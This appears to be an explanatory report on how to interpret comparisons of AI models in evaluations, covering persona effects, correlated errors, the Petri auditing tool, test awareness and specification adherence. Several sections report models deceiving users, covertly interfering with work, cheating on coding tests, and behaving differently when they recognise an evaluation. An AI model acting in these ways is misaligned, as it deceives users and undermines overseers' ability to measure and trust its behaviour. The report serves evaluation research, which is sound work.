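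This doesn't prove that personas never matter for accuracy. The default system prompt already called the model "a very intelligent assistant", so the baseline included some flattery. Personas also sometimes changed the results on individual questions a great deal, in both directions, and averaging hides those changes. The models are also at least a generation old. Still, an evaluator choosing a model for factual questions can reasonably leave out expert personas and spend the budget on more models and questions.

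### Does a persona effect in one model predict another's?

If the nurse persona had the same effect in every model, the invented team could measure it in Model A and skip it in Models B and C. The study by Zhou and colleagues, mentioned near the start of this report, is the most thorough test of this so far.

Each prompt contained one attribute of a persona, such as "You accept moderate risk", and two possible answers, A and B. The 57 attributes ranged from age and country to sleep and social media use. The persona effect is the change in the log odds of answer A when one value of an attribute replaces another. The researchers fitted their predictions on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. They used seven pairs of checkpoints (saved versions of a model). Each pair had one checkpoint from before the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and one from after.

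For each pair they fitted a multiplier, which they call a gain:

effect after training ≈ gain × effect before training

If the gain for risk tolerance is 2, an effect of 0.5 before training becomes 1.0 after it (invented figures). The simplest version uses one gain for everything, on the theory that training just turns all persona effects up or down. The detailed version has a separate gain for each attribute in each of three types of question, 171 in all. The score for a prediction is

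Q² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared effects)

so perfect predictions score 1 and predicting no persona effect at all scores 0.

A transfer rescales the 171 gains from one pair by a single number fitted to a second pair, then uses them to predict the second pair's effects. Of the 42 possible transfers among seven pairs, 40 did worse than a single shared gain, and 29 of those losses were statistically significant. OLMo-3 shows the problem most clearly. Its own gains raised Q² by 0.031 over a shared gain, while gains from the other pairs lowered it by an average of 0.018.

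Part of the loss came from the strictness of the test. The significant losses disappeared when a second fitted number was added, which can shrink the borrowed differences between attributes towards zero. But little reason to borrow remained, since the median benefit over a shared gain was 0.03 points.

Patterns of gains can look similar across models and still transfer badly. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which one model's gains for two attributes are 1.1 and 0.9, and another's are 0.9 and 1.1. The usual similarity measure, which does not subtract the shared average of 1, gives about 0.98. But using the first model's gains for the second produces roughly four times the squared error of using a single gain for both attributes.

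These results concern how training changes persona effects, but few evaluators have access to a model from before its training. A secondary test in the paper is closer to their situation. It used the effects measured in one finished model, rescaled once, to predict the effects in another. The median Q² was 0.47, with a range from 0.38 to 0.70, and the best result was between two models trained from the same original checkpoint. One model's persona effects therefore partly predict another's, but around half of the squared size of the effects remains unexplained.

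Rewording the prompt also changes the effects, even when the model stays the same. The researchers changed the template's wording, including the perspective from which the model answers, and predicted the new effects from the old ones. In six finished models, a single rescaling of the old effects gave a Q² of 0.70 to 0.82, which is better than when predicting from one model to another. Without rescaling, the old effects scored only 0.28 in Qwen3. Fitting new gains for each attribute predicted better than unchanged reuse in all six models, and significantly better than the single rescaling in four. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt, or only the country where the persona lived, usually made the predictions less inaccurate than rewording the template did.

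The length of the persona also matters. When the researchers put a trait into a full personal profile, its effect in the untrained checkpoints shrank to between 2 and 10% of its size in a one-line persona. An effect measured with "I am a nurse" might therefore be much weaker in a product that gives the model a page of user details.

These were open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their probabilities came from the first token of the answer, which can differ from what a model writes when it answers freely. Larger models might resemble one another more, but a coding experiment, *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), gives no sign of it. It gave two models long biographies with no instructions about coding. One frontier model's answers changed in length and correctness, and when given a research librarian's biography, it hedged and declined to write code. The other model's answers barely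 changed.

The team can use the nurse effect in one model to plan the next study, for instance by guessing the effect's direction and size, but not to fill an empty column.

### When to average over personas or models

An average over personas makes sense when the personas represent a known mix of users, as with the public website in the earlier example. A plain average of the no-persona, nurse, 75-year-old and gardener results doesn't represent any real group of people. Kishore notes that choosing which versions of a prompt to include is a substantive decision that statistics can't settle, and the same is true of personas.

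Averaging is also harmless if the models keep the same order, and about the same gaps, under every persona, but often they don't. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) compared personas described by demographic details with personas primed by a scenario. The scenario raised GPT-4.1's score by 7.4 points and lowered GPT-4.1-Mini's by 6.6. The average change is 0.4 points, so a reader who saw only the average might conclude that the format of the persona makes no difference.

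Averaging over models carries the same risk. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), 16 models playing professionals disclosed that they were AI in 2.8% to 74.2% of answers, and model size was a weak predictor of disclosure. The mean of those 16 rates would be a poor guess for another model's rate. An average weighted by how many people use each model can still be useful for claims about what the public receives, as long as the range is reported with it.

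Sometimes the direction of a persona's effect can be pooled across models even though its size can't. In *Curbside Chatbots*, the Anthropic and OpenAI models all recommended a professional less often to clinicians, but by very different amounts. It is fair to summarise that set by saying the rate fell for clinicians, but not by giving an average drop.

To justify averaging the nurse effect across models, the team should decide beforehand how large a difference between models it can tolerate, then check that the whole confidence interval for each difference lies within that limit. A non-significant interaction isn't enough, because with 100 questions and five runs, the difference between two models' nurse effects has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. As an invented example, suppose the team sets the limit at 4 points, runs enough questions, and finds drops of 10, 12 and 9 points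 in its three models, with every interval for the differences inside ±4. It could then report a single nurse effect of about 10 points, with the three separate results underneath.

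## Deciding what a difference between models shows

A table of rates isn't enough to settle claims about safety, patients or training. In the invented team's results, with no persona, Model A advised seeing a doctor in 80% of its answers and Model B in 60%. If a news site reported this under the headline "Model A is safer for patients because its developer trains for caution", the headline could be wrong even if both figures were right.

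### From different answers to a safer model

The headline depends on a chain of claims, and each one needs evidence that the earlier ones don't supply.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| These answers differ | Complete logs and accurate scoring |
| The models would also differ on other health questions | A gap well beyond its standard error, on questions that nobody chose to suit one model |
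| The models cause the difference | Comparable settings, verified endpoints and a judge that favours neither model |
| Model A's answers are safer | An independent standard for what a safe answer is |
| Real patients are safer with Model A | Tests under the conditions in which patients use it |
| The developer's training explains this | Several models from each developer, and information about how it trained them |

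*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) uses a case from legal research to show that a benchmark result and a study of real use can each be sound without together supporting a conclusion. Similarly, one study might show that Model A often advises seeing a doctor, and another that patients who see a doctor early do better, but neither would show that patients follow Model A's advice.

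What a test is meant to measure also determines which claim a flaw undermines. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a token limit. A tight limit makes the score wrong if the test is meant to measure what a model can do. If the test is meant to measure one exact combination of model, scaffold and budget, the score is right but may not apply to other combinations.

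Claims about rare harms need especially large tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends calculating before a test which claims its sample size could establish. For example, if a model gives no harmful answers in 200 independent trials, its true rate could still be 1.5%, because a model with that rate would pass all 200 about 5% of the time. At that rate, it would give about 15,000 harmful answers in a million similar conversations.

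### Prompts that suit one model

The way prompts are developed can make a test favour a model. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful behaviour by AI agents in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, set in an AI company, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 did so in one, and the other ten models never did.

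Chance can't explain a gap of 11 to 0. But Lynch and colleagues refined the scenario by trying it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They warn that a low rate for another model may only mean they didn't find the version of the scenario most likely to provoke the behaviour in that model. The result is good evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly behaves this way in this scenario, but weak evidence that it is worse than the other models in general.

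An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Models A and B each advise seeing a doctor on 120 of 200 draft questions, or 60%, and whether one gives the advice on a question is unrelated to whether the other does. The evaluator has been trying the drafts on Model B. To make the test hard, they keep the 80 questions on which Model B didn't give the advice and 20 of the others. Model B now scores 20% and Model A still scores about 60%, although they are equally cautious.

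Having a language model write the questions can cause a milder version of the problem. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write test prompts, answer them and judge its own answers. They kept some prompts that it had answered well and some that it had answered badly, then gave them to 15 other models. This selection probably made the test harder for GPT-4.1 than for models with different weaknesses.

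The simplest protection is to take the questions from a source that doesn't involve any of the tested models. If models have to write them, each developer's model can write an equal share, and the evaluator can check whether the results depend on which model wrote the question.

### Several models from one developer

Models from the same developer may share training data, methods and even an original checkpoint, so five of them provide less evidence than five unrelated models would. If all five models from one developer score higher than five from another, the result does not amount to five independent replications.

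*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if wrong answers were picked at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, coming from the same company raised the rate by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models' errors were also more alike, even when the models came from different companies.

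When n results have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors when they estimated quantities. Thirty estimates, each from a different model, therefore gave only as much information as 1.65 independent ones. Agreement among ten models is thus weaker evidence that an answer is right than it seems.

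Errors that all models share cancel out when an evaluator compares two developers. Any extra similarity within each developer's models still matters, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between the errors of related image-and-text models and 0.53 between those of unrelated ones. In the estimation study, related models were not distinguishably more alike than unrelated ones.

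A developer's models can also differ a lot from one another. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had models compare descriptions of businesses. The OpenAI models gave identical response patterns, but Anthropic's models differed significantly between versions, as did Google's. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) cites a study of 18 models grading programming assignments. Models from the same company tended to grade alike, though the full-size versions did better than the "mini" and "nano" ones.

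A claim about a difference between developers needs several models from each, with every model's result shown separately. Testing more than one generation also helps, because a difference that appears in only one release may have come from a decision the developer later reversed. Even a consistent difference wouldn't identify the cause, which could be the training data, later training or a filter outside the model.

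### Petri 2.0 and conversations that adapt

Petri is an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 for testing how models behave in long simulated conversations. The evaluator writes a short scenario description. An auditor model then plays the user, invents any tools and documents the scenario needs, and makes up a result whenever the tested model uses a tool. A judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception or cooperation with misuse.

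Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) compared models from several developers. Two auditors (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1) each ran 181 scenarios once on every model, producing 362 transcripts per model. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored each transcript, for 1,086 scores per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by taking an action nobody had asked for and then misdescribing it.

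The 1,086 scores are far from independent, because six of them come from each scenario. There was only one run per scenario and auditor, so the data can't separate random variation between runs from differences between auditors. Anthropic switched off reasoning for its own and OpenAI's models to draw out more varied behaviour, so the comparison with other developers' models may partly reflect that setting.

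Anthropic treats the scores as meaningful mainly relative to each other, because the absolute values depend on how many scenarios give a model a chance to misbehave. Suppose that 20 of the 181 scenarios tempt a model to deceive the user and that it does so in half of them (invented figures). If each deception scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the model's average is 10/181, or 0.055. With 20 more scenarios of the same kind, the average would rise to 20/201, or 0.10, even though the model would be no more deceptive than before.

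Relative scores can also depend on the mix of scenarios. Suppose Model A misbehaves in 40% of coding scenarios and 10% of chat scenarios, and Model B in 20% of each. If the test has equal numbers of each type, Model A averages 25% and looks worse than Model B. If only a quarter of the scenarios involve coding, Model A averages 17.5% and looks better. Results for each type of scenario are therefore more useful than one overall ranking.

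The models also don't get identical conversations. Anthropic designed the auditor to adjust when a model does something unexpected, so a model that refuses the first request may get a subtler second one, while a model that agrees may get a worse one. This makes the test more realistic, because real users also adapt, but each score then reflects both the tested model's behaviour and the auditor's reaction to it. Using two auditors helps, as long as the evaluator checks that both rank the models in the same order. A more controlled check gives every model the same prewritten opening conversation and compares only the next reply.

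### When models recognise a test

Test awareness is a model's recognition that it is being evaluated. It can distort a comparison if some models recognise tests more often than others, or react to them differently. The measured rate of harmful behaviour is

measured rate = (1 − s) × rate when unaware + s × rate when aware

where s is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test. In this invented example, all three models behave equally badly when they don't suspect anything:

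| | Share of runs aware | Harmful when unaware | Harmful when aware | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 20% | 5% | 11% |
| Model B | 10% | 20% | 5% | 18.5% |
| Model C | 60% | 20% | 30% | 26% |

Model A looks safest because it often spots the test and behaves better. Model C spots it just as often but behaves worse.

Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports behaviour in Gemini similar to Model C's. The researchers used Gemini's written reasoning to classify its interpretation of the situation. Gemini took fewer unethical actions than usual when it treated the situation as a possible trap or safety test, and more when it treated it as a puzzle or a simulation to play along with. Misbehaviour in real use could therefore be more or less common than a test result suggests. The data don't prove that Gemini's interpretations caused its actions.

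Evidence on other models is mixed too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark, and others in which reasoning about a test reduced covert actions. In the scenario from Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a possible test in 12 of 20 runs, while models from other developers did so in at most two. Gemini interfered covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show that awareness mattered.

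Dropping the runs in which a model mentions a test doesn't solve the problem. The model may have suspected a test without writing it down, and the remaining runs may be those with the subtlest scenarios. Developers also reveal different amounts of their models' reasoning. Google DeepMind measured test awareness only in Gemini because it had Gemini's full reasoning but only summaries for Claude and GPT.

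Another approach is to measure how easily a model can tell tests from real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, showed a judge model one transcript from a test and one from real use. The "realism win rate" is how often the judge picks the test as the real one, so 50% means the judge can't tell them apart. In tests of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheats on programming tasks, giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the amount of cheating didn't change significantly.

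Sonnet 4.5 also mistook some real conversations for tests, particularly those with harmful requests. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. Because models can suspect a test in real use too, the distortion depends on how much more often a model suspects one during the evaluation than with real users.

### What happens when tests become more realistic

Anthropic made two changes in Petri 2.0 to reduce test awareness. It rewrote many scenarios by hand, adding specific names and background and making the opportunities to misbehave less obvious. It also added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. On Claude models, the median relative drop in spoken awareness was 21.7% with the new scenarios, 37.2% with the classifier and 47.3% with both. Plenty of awareness can remain even with both changes, since a 47.3% relative drop would take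 a hypothetical awareness score of 0.30 to about 0.16.

Rates of misbehaviour stayed about the same for most models, but several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The planted opportunity now came later, among routine material, and the transcripts suggested that the rate fell because some models missed or ignored it. An evaluator who looked only at the scores could have mistaken the drop for restraint.

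Evaluators can record whether each model noticed an opportunity to misbehave, as well as whether it took it. Suppose Models A and B each misuse a planted password in 10 of 100 runs, but Model A notices the password in 90 runs and Model B in only 20 (invented figures). Model A then misuses the password in 11% of the runs where it notices it, and Model B in 50%. A successor to Model B that reads documents more carefully could be much more dangerous.

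Making a test more realistic can also change how models compare. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor draft several versions of each action and improve them using feedback from a copy of the tested model. The score for concerning behaviour rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5. The realistic conversations used gradual pressure, which the Claude models were more likely to give in to, instead of the blunt requests and dramatic triggers that had provoked GPT-5.5.

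This method made the conversations less comparable. GPT-5.5's feedback stayed focused on the scenario's purpose in about 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8, so its tests drifted further from the original scenarios. Its score also fell in the scenarios that stayed on topic, so drift can't fully explain the fall. Realism also remained low, although the win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5.

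Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3% of simulated runs, and that more realistic settings with fewer nudges tended to bring sabotage close to zero. Given these results and the Claude results, an evaluator can't apply one correction for realism to every model.

If each model runs in its own scaffold, a difference between models may come from the scaffold instead. Petri 3.0, released in May 2026, has an add-on called Dish that runs the tested model inside a real scaffold, such as Claude Code. The system prompt and tool definitions are then real, but the auditor still makes up most of the tool results, according to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*. In 24 coding scenarios, Dish raised the realism win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, a summary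 of the same work, reports little change in spoken awareness or concerning behaviour.

Anthropic also handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, as *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 8 May. Anthropic said that independence from any AI developer would help people see the results as neutral. Petri's development is no longer run by a company whose models it ranks. But whoever runs a comparison still chooses the scenarios, auditors and judges, so readers need to check those choices regardless of who maintains the software.

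### Scenarios chosen for disagreement

A model specification sets out how a developer wants its models to behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (October 2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for situations that specifications don't settle. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had three models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. They then added versions in which the user clearly favoured one of the two values.

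Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for scoring the answers, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). Disagreement was the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using the larger of the figures for the two values. A standard deviation of 1.5 counted as high. For example, six models scoring 5 and six scoring 2 would produce that figure.

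Of more than 300,000 scenarios, over 220,000 showed a meaningful difference between at least two models, and over 70,000 (about 23%) showed marked divergence across most of them. Every scenario forced a choice between values, so these figures don't show how often leading models diverge on everyday requests. If, hypothetically, one everyday request in 1,000 forced such a choice and models diverged on 23% of those, users would meet such a case about once in 4,300 requests. The study has no data to estimate how many everyday requests actually force such a choice.

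Choosing scenarios on which models disagree raises the rates further. Zhang and colleagues had three judge models check five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, counting an answer as a problem if most judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. At least one of the five models had a problem in 23.9% of randomly chosen scenarios, but in 82.1% of those on which OpenAI's models disagreed strongly. All five had a problem in 1.1% of the random scenarios and 5.1% of the high-disagreement ones. High-disagreement scenarios help a developer find gaps in its rules, but the rates they produce don't measure how often its models break those rules.

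The study also found patterns by developer. Ethical responsibility appeared more often in responses from Claude models, efficiency in those from OpenAI's models, and emotional depth in those from Gemini and Grok. Models from the same developer didn't group together on other values, such as business effectiveness. Zhang and colleagues note that the values came from Claude's conversations and that Claude models did most of the scoring. They also don't attribute the differences to specifications alone, since the original training data and other parts of training could contribute.

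### Whose standard counts

To call one model better behaved than another, an evaluator needs a standard of good behaviour. Testing each model against its developer's own specification shows whether the company does what it promises, but two companies can promise different things, so their models may be held to different standards.

The 2026 audit *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* split Anthropic's specification into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's into 197, then used Petri and a second search method to look for violations. On Anthropic's rules, the violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. On OpenAI's, it fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. Because the two companies' rules differ, the 2.0% and 3.6% rates don't show that Claude behaves better than GPT. It is also unclear from the audit whether the improvements came from training on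 the specifications, better training in general or test awareness.

An older model may also break a rule because the rule didn't exist when OpenAI trained it. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) points out that OpenAI updates its specification and its models on separate schedules, and that outsiders don't know which version of the specification the company used for a given model.

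OpenAI's own test has this problem, as Guo and Wolfe (2026) acknowledge in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. The judge was GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the model with the highest score. They used 596 prompts, mostly simple everyday requests, and reported compliance of 72% for GPT-4o and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. They advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often people make such requests.

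GPT-4o fails 28% of the time in OpenAI's test and 11.7% in the outside audit, even though the audit put models under adversarial pressure. The tests use different prompts and count failures differently. OpenAI's judge scores each answer from 1 to 7, and any score below 6 counts as a failure. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) similarly found, using five other safety tests, that scores depend on the testing protocol and don't measure a fixed property of the model.

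Following a specification to the letter isn't always good behaviour. OpenAI's specification required models to give a disclaimer and generic advice in dangerous situations. In SpecEval, judges marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though CPR could save a life. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule and the judges' literal reading of it.

The same problem could affect the health matrix. One developer might tell its models to suggest a doctor whenever in doubt, and another to avoid unnecessary warnings. Model A at 80% and Model B at 60% could then both be following their developers' instructions perfectly. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how closely their models follow their specifications. Such reports would help readers judge whether a company keeps its promises. Judging whether patients get safe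 advice requires a standard that neither developer wrote, such as doctors' judgements of which questions need a medical appointment.

### Checking someone else's matrix

A reader can check the headline "Model A is safer for patients because its developer trains for caution" in the order below, starting with faults that would undermine every conclusion and ending with those that affect only the broadest claims. The headline and all the findings are invented.

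1. Match each part of the headline to a number. The matrix shows how often each model advises seeing a doctor. It contains no measure of patients' safety and no information about training.

2. Check the logs and settings. Both models have all 500 answers, with similar numbers of refusals and none cut short. They ran in the same week, at the reasoning effort the team requested, through their developers' own endpoints.

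3. Compare the gap with its error. Each rate has a standard error of 4.1 points, so the 20-point gap has one of at most about 5.8 if the models' results on the questions aren't negatively correlated. The 95% interval runs from about 9 to 31 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

4. Find out who chose the questions, and when. The team drew them at random from a public collection before it had tried any of them on a model. If it had collected Model B's mistakes first, the reader could stop here.

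5. Read some answers beside their scores. In 30 answers from each model, the judges' verdicts match the reader's own. None of the judges comes from either model's developer.

6. Test the word "safer". Doctors who haven't seen the answers decide that 50 of the 100 questions call for an appointment. On those, Model A advises one 96% of the time and Model B 92%, a gap that could easily be chance with so few questions. On the other 50, the rates are 64% and 28%. Most of Model A's extra caution therefore goes to people who don't need a doctor.

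7. Compare the test with real use. Patients use an app with its own system prompt, ask follow-up questions and often mention their age or job. The team sent single questions, and the headline uses only the no-persona column. Nobody checked whether either model treated the questions as a test. A trial in the actual app, using questions from real patients, would help with all of these.

8. Count the models behind the claim about the developer. There is one from each company, and neither company has described how it trained its model to handle health questions. The last part of the headline has no support.

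An accurate headline would be "Model A tells more people to see a doctor than Model B, mostly when they don't need to".
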